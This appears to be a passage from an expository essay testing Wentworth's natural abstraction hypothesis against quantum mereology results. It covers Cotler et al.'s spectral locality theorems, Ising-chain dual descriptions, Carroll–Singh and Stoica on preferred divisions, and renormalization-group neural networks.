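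A 1,024-dimensional Hilbert space can be divided into ten qubits, but nothing in the space itself determines how. Physicists usually start with the qubits, so they don't have to choose a division. If we start with the whole space, we have to choose a tensor product structure, which treats it as a combination of smaller spaces. This is the quantum version of choosing variables. Four classical states can be described with two yes-or-no variables in three ways, but the ways to divide a four-dimensional Hilbert space into two qubits form a continuous family. Even if we ignore changes inside each qubit, it takes nine numbers to specify one division into two qubits, and more than a million to specify one into ten.

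Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017), in *Locality from the Spectrum*, asked whether the Hamiltonian is enough to find the right division of a system into parts. The only property of the Hamiltonian that doesn't depend on how we describe the space is its spectrum, the list of energies the system can have. They were therefore asking whether we can identify a system's parts from this list alone.

They look for divisions that make the Hamiltonian local, meaning a sum of terms that each involve only a few parts. Most Hamiltonians have no such division. A Hamiltonian on ten qubits has 1,024 energies, but 436 numbers are enough to specify any Hamiltonian whose terms each involve at most two qubits. So almost no list of 1,024 energies belongs to a Hamiltonian of this kind.

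A second local description of the same Hamiltonian would therefore be a surprising coincidence, but this counting argument doesn't rule one out. Cotler and colleagues call such a description a dual. They don't count descriptions that differ only in the order of the parts, in changes inside each part, or in the sign of the imaginary unit i. They prove two theorems about any given class of local Hamiltonians, such as all those for ten qubits with two-qubit terms:

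1. If a single typical example has no duals arbitrarily close to it, almost all Hamiltonians in the class have at most finitely many duals.
2. In that case, almost all of them have the same number of duals, provided we also count some mathematical solutions that aren't physically possible.

The first theorem holds because the Hamiltonians with arbitrarily close duals are the solutions of polynomial equations. A polynomial is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere, so if one Hamiltonian has no arbitrarily close duals, almost all Hamiltonians lack them. Together, the theorems imply that if one suitable Hamiltonian has no duals at all, almost no other Hamiltonians have any.

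Cotler and colleagues found their examples by computer. They could change a random ten-qubit Hamiltonian slightly in 30 independent ways without changing its energies. Changes within individual qubits account for all 30, three per qubit, so this Hamiltonian has no nearby duals. They then generated 1,000 random Hamiltonians for rings of six qubits in which every neighbouring pair interacts in the same way, and searched from a random starting point for another Hamiltonian with the same energies as each one. Every search ended at the original or a trivial variant of it. This is good evidence for small systems but not a proof, because a search can miss solutions. They expect the result to hold for larger systems too, but their theorems don't cover infinite ones.

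If this extends to real physics, it is very close to what Wentworth needs for his appeal to locality. The law of motion would determine the parts, and we could choose only how to describe the inside of each one, which doesn't affect the abstractions. However, "almost all" means only that a Hamiltonian with randomly chosen numbers would have no dual. The laws of physics may be an exception, since they don't look random and the best-known duals belong to simple, symmetric Hamiltonians.

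### A magnet with two local descriptions

One of these exceptions is the Ising chain in a transverse field, a quantum version of the Ising magnet. It is a row of n spins. Let Zi be +1 if spin i points up and −1 if it points down, and let Xi be the operation that flips spin i. For positive J and h, the Hamiltonian is:

H = −J(Z1Z2 + Z2Z3 + ... + Zn−1Zn) − h(X1 + X2 + ... + Xn)

The J terms lower the energy whenever two neighbouring spins point the same way. The h terms come from a magnetic field at right angles to the up-down direction, which tends to flip the spins. When h is smaller than J, the chain is in its ordered phase, and most spins point the same way.

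We can also describe the chain by its domain walls, the places where neighbouring spins disagree. Let Di = ZiZi+1, which is −1 if there is a wall between spins i and i+1 and +1 if there isn't. Let Fi = X1X2...Xi, which flips every spin from the first to the ith. This adds or removes a wall just after spin i and leaves all the other walls alone. The last spin has no neighbour to its right, so Dn is just Zn. The same Hamiltonian is now:

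H = −J(D1 + D2 + ... + Dn−1) − h(F1 + F1F2 + F2F3 + ... + Fn−1Fn)

Each term still involves at most two neighbouring parts. Away from the ends, this is the same kind of chain with J and h swapped.

The two descriptions differ in which information is redundant. Suppose the chain is in its lowest-energy state and someone measures whether each spin is up or down. As h approaches zero, the spins all point the same way, with all up and all down equally likely. Any single spin is then enough to determine the chain's direction, which is a natural latent over the spins. In the domain-wall description, D1 to Dn−1 are all +1 and only Dn varies, so no information is redundant.

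This difference remains when h is larger. Pierre Pfeuty solved the chain exactly in 1970, and his formula for the average alignment of the spins is (1 − h²/J²)^(1/8). When h is half of J, variables far from the ends of a long chain compare like this:

| | Spins (Z) | Domain walls (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct interactions | Neighbours only | Neighbours only |
| Chance of guessing the chain's direction from one variable | 98% | 50% |
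| Information shared by two very distant variables | 0.78 bits | Practically none |

We can't tell the direction from even a complete list of the walls, because flipping every spin reverses the direction and leaves every wall in place. We could measure the F variables instead, but in the ordered phase their correlations also fade with distance. When h is greater than J, the F variables, unlike the spins, line up over long distances. But the term −hF1 then fixes which way they line up, so their direction isn't an uncertain bit that they could share.

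In the 100-bit chain of noisy copies, two-way locality excluded the flips because we had taken the original bits as given. Here it would exclude whichever description we didn't start with, so we can't use it to choose between them. If we start with the spins, each Di depends on only two neighbouring spins, but Fi depends on a whole stretch of them. If we start with the walls, each Xi is a product of at most two neighbouring F variables, but Zi is the product of every D from i to the end of the chain.

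We can break the tie by including more of the world. Suppose a compass needle next to the first of 100 spins interacts with that spin. In the spin description, this adds a term that involves only the needle and Z1. In the domain-wall description, the term involves the needle and all 100 D variables, so the Hamiltonian is no longer local. Kicking a chair favours the positions of its atoms over their offsets from the centre of mass for the same reason. But this argument assumes that the needle is a single part, so we also have to ask how to divide up the needle's surroundings.

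### Looking for classical behaviour

In *Quantum Mereology*, Carroll and Singh (2020) also use a system's environment. They look for the division into system and environment that makes the system behave most like an object in classical physics. Such a system should have some states in which it stays almost unentangled with its environment (entanglement is the quantum form of dependence between parts). The quantity that the environment responds to, usually position, should also stay predictable.

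Their algorithm gives each possible division a score:

1. Find a quantity of the system, paired with one of the environment, that the interaction between the two disturbs as little as possible.
2. Take starting states in which the system's quantity is almost definite and there is no entanglement.
3. Calculate how fast entanglement grows and how fast the quantity spreads out, measuring both as entropies.
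4. Take the larger of the two rates and average it over the starting states.

The division with the lowest score is the most classical. A typical Hamiltonian has no division with a low score, so classical behaviour requires a special kind of Hamiltonian, just as locality does.

Carroll and Singh tried this on two identical oscillators, such as weights on springs, that interact through their positions. They started from the usual division into two oscillators and altered it at random, first gradually and then in larger steps. The usual division had the lowest score, and the scores of very different divisions levelled off at much higher values. However, they already knew the answer, and they fixed the sizes of the two parts in advance. They say it is unclear how practical a search from scratch would be.

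The test also left out an important alternative way to divide the system. The interaction is proportional to the product of the two positions, a and b. If s = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2, then ab = (s² − d²)/2, so s and d don't interact. If they start out unentangled, they stay unentangled, which makes this division perfect by the entanglement criterion alone. It is also the description by centre of mass and separation that Jenner and colleagues used in their objection. Carroll and Singh leave out divisions that decouple the oscillators because their method assumes a strong interaction. In a real room, air and light would affect each weight at its own location, which is a better reason to prefer the positions, but we would need to test that on a model that includes them.

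### Unique laws and ambiguous states

Stoica (2021), in *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure*, argues that no method can find a unique division from only the Hamiltonian and the system's state. His theorem is that any structure defined from these alone is either not unique or unable to distinguish physically different states.

The simplest case is one day's evolution, a rotation of the Hilbert space that turns today's state into tomorrow's and leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged. A rule that uses only the Hamiltonian and the state must therefore treat the two days as equivalent. If it produces a unique division into parts, the state must have the same relation to that division on both days. Two parts that are unentangled today would have to be unentangled on every other day, which isn't how real systems behave.

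Stoica doesn't dispute the theorems of Cotler and colleagues. The results are compatible because Cotler and colleagues count two divisions as the same if the Hamiltonian looks the same in both, even when the state looks different.

For example, suppose two qubits don't interact and the Hamiltonian is Z1 + 2Z2, so the possible energies are 3, 1, −1 and −3. Let the state be an equal combination of all four energy levels. In the original division, the qubits are unentangled and share no information. Now reverse the sign of one energy level's amplitude, then divide the space as before. This gives a second division of the same system. In this division, the Hamiltonian is still Z1 + 2Z2, but the qubits are maximally entangled, and suitable measurements on both would give perfectly correlated results. So even if the law of motion determines what kinds of parts there are and how they interact, it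 may not determine how much information they share.

Physicists normally avoid this problem by choosing a division once and keeping it as the state changes. Stoica points out that this choice is extra information, beyond the Hamiltonian and the state. He discusses a possible solution for systems that have finitely many energies with no simple numerical relations between them. Given enough time, the evolution of such a system comes arbitrarily close to any rotation that leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged. The competing divisions would then all describe the same history at different times, and that history might be unique even if the division at a given moment isn't. Stoica rejects this solution for our universe because several different states often have the same energy and some energies form a continuous range.

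The argument is ongoing. In 2025, Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio proposed a construction as a counterexample to Stoica's theorem. Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, replied that the construction selects a division by fixing an infinite list of numbers that describe how entangled the state is. He argues that because entanglement changes over time, one must either keep changing the list to match, fix it at one special moment, or accept that entanglement never changes, which experiments contradict. He compares this to putting particle masses into a theory by hand and then claiming that the theory explains them.

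Stoica's basic argument seems right, but natural abstraction research can also use measurements, which connect particular variables to the actual state of the world, so it doesn't have to derive everything from a Hamiltonian and a state. Stoica leaves room for a weaker program that derives some features of the laws rather than a complete description of the world. That would be enough for Wentworth's purposes if the laws allowed only one set of local variables and measurements supplied the rest of the description.

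Showing this would require a proof that Hamiltonians with the symmetries of real physics have a single local description, even in infinite systems. A realistic theory with two local descriptions that make different information redundant would show the opposite. The AdS/CFT correspondence, which relates certain theories of gravity to theories without gravity in one fewer dimension, is a partial example. Carroll and Singh list it among the evidence that the ultimate theory of quantum gravity isn't made of strictly local parts. Locality could still be an extremely good approximation for objects like gears and chairs.

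### Wentworth's simulations

Even if physics allows several sets of variables, they might all lead to the same abstractions in practice. Wentworth's Topos Institute slides include a simulation that measures how much distant regions of a system vary together. He calculates the covariance between each variable in one region and each variable in another. A singular value decomposition splits the resulting matrix into pairs of patterns, one in each region, and ranks the pairs by their singular values, which measure how strongly the two patterns vary together. If only a few singular values are large, a few numbers per region account for almost all of the covariance.

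The first five values were about 598,000, 121, 0.19, 0.001 and 0.0002. The first is nearly 5,000 times the second, so a single number per region accounts for practically all the covariance.

Such a steep fall can arise even in a simple linear system, where each variable is a weighted sum of others plus noise. Wentworth already had a working method for linear systems when he began his project to test the hypothesis. Suppose each layer of such a system contains three independent quantities, whose correlations from one layer to the next are 0.99, 0.9 and 0.8, and noise keeps their variances constant. Fifty layers away, the correlations are about 0.61, 0.005 and 0.00001. The modest differences in correlation compound with each layer, so at that distance only the first quantity still matters.

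In this model, the thickness of the patches doesn't affect how much information they share. Two single layers that are 50 layers apart share about 0.33 bits, nearly all of it about the longest-lasting quantity. Patches ten layers thick, with their facing layers still 50 apart, share exactly the same information, because each facing layer is a Markov blanket between the rest of its patch and the other patch. But replacing the later layers with the noise added at each one removes all the shared information, just as listing the copying errors did in the chain of noisy copies. The model therefore supports Wentworth's claim for some changes to the grid but not for every redescription.

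Covariance also has the weakness that, unlike mutual information, it depends on units. Suppose two distant quantities are jointly normal, each with a variance of a million, and have a correlation of 0.01. Their covariance is 10,000, but their mutual information is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Another jointly normal pair, with variances of 0.0001 and a correlation of 0.9, has a covariance of only 0.00009 but about 1.2 bits of mutual information. A list of singular values could therefore rank the second pair far below the first, despite its much higher mutual information. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation helps, but comparing canonical correlations is better because they stay the same under any invertible linear recoding within each region.

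Wentworth also compared the patterns for regions 1 and 2 with those for regions 2 and 3. If region 2 has one natural summary, it should be the same whichever distant region we want to predict, so this is a useful check. But it changes only the regions and keeps the same variables.

He had hoped to extend his linear method to chaotic systems by treating small regions as approximately linear. This failed because looking only at a small region doesn't show which information chaos will erase. Exact calculation was also infeasible, so he returned to theory and arrived at the Telephone Theorem.

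### Finding coarse variables on a lattice

Statistical physicists have taken a similar idea further. In renormalization, they replace a detailed model with a coarser one, for example by replacing each two-by-two block of spins with a single spin, and then repeat the process. It usually takes physical insight to decide what to keep from each block. In 2018, Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel trained neural networks to do this:

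1. Choose a block of neighbouring sites on a lattice.
2. Ignore a buffer of sites around it.
3. Find the short summary of the block that has the most mutual information with the sites beyond the buffer.

This is almost the same as information at a distance. The width of the buffer determines what counts as far away, and the experimenter limits the size of the summary in advance.

They tested the method on a two-dimensional Ising magnet. For a two-by-two block, the network gave all four spins equal weight, which is close to the majority rule that physicists had used for decades. By repeating the process, they estimated the exponent that describes how quickly the range of the correlations grows near the temperature at which the magnet loses its order. They got about 1, which agrees with the exact solution.

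Their other main test used dominoes that cover a square lattice without overlapping. They added pairs of spins that were strongly correlated with each other but with nothing else. The network left out these spins and found quantities resembling an electric field, which physicists already used to describe domino coverings. This was a good test because a method that selected the strongest correlations of any kind would have kept the added spins.

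Later work connected the method more closely to locality. In 2020, Patrick Lenggenhager and colleagues proved that if the summaries keep all the information each block has about its surroundings, the coarser model doesn't have longer-range interactions than the original. They illustrated this with Ising chains, including some with random interaction strengths. In 2024, Doruk Efe Gökmen and colleagues applied the approach to less regular systems, including random networks and a quasicrystal, whose pattern never repeats.

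These studies are better evidence for Wentworth's definition than his own simulation, because the summaries match quantities that physicists had found useful for other reasons. They provide less evidence about variable choice, because in every case the researchers supplied the sites, the variable at each site and the connections between sites. The work on quasicrystals and random networks uses different grids for different systems, but it doesn't compare two descriptions of the same system. Cotler and colleagues varied the description of a single system, but they looked for locality rather than redundant information.

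Textbook results let us compare two sets of variables for the two-dimensional Ising magnet at the temperature where it loses its order. The first set is the spins. The second records whether each pair of neighbouring spins agrees, and together with one of the original spins it determines the whole state. The correlation between distant spins is proportional to the distance to the power of −1/4, while for distant agreement variables the power is −2. At 16 times the distance, the correlation between spins is half as large, and the correlation between agreement variables is smaller by a factor of 256.

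Someone who could keep only one number per block would keep roughly the average direction if they started with the spins, but something like the energy if they started with the agreement variables, since the energy depends on how many neighbours disagree. Both quantities are useful, but the agreement variables don't determine the direction. The choice of low-level variables therefore affects the abstraction even in one of the best-understood systems in physics.

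However, most people would choose the spins, and Wentworth's claim is only about reasonable choices. To test it, researchers could simulate one material and describe it using grids with different cell sizes, some fixed in space and some moving with the material. They would calculate the best summary for each grid, then measure how uncertain each summary remains once we know another. If the uncertainty were always close to zero, the choice among these grids would hardly matter for that material. If some grids gave summaries that the others couldn't determine, locality alone wouldn't be enough to make observers agree. They would need to choose the grids before seeing the results, or they could dismiss any grid that disagreed as unreasonable.
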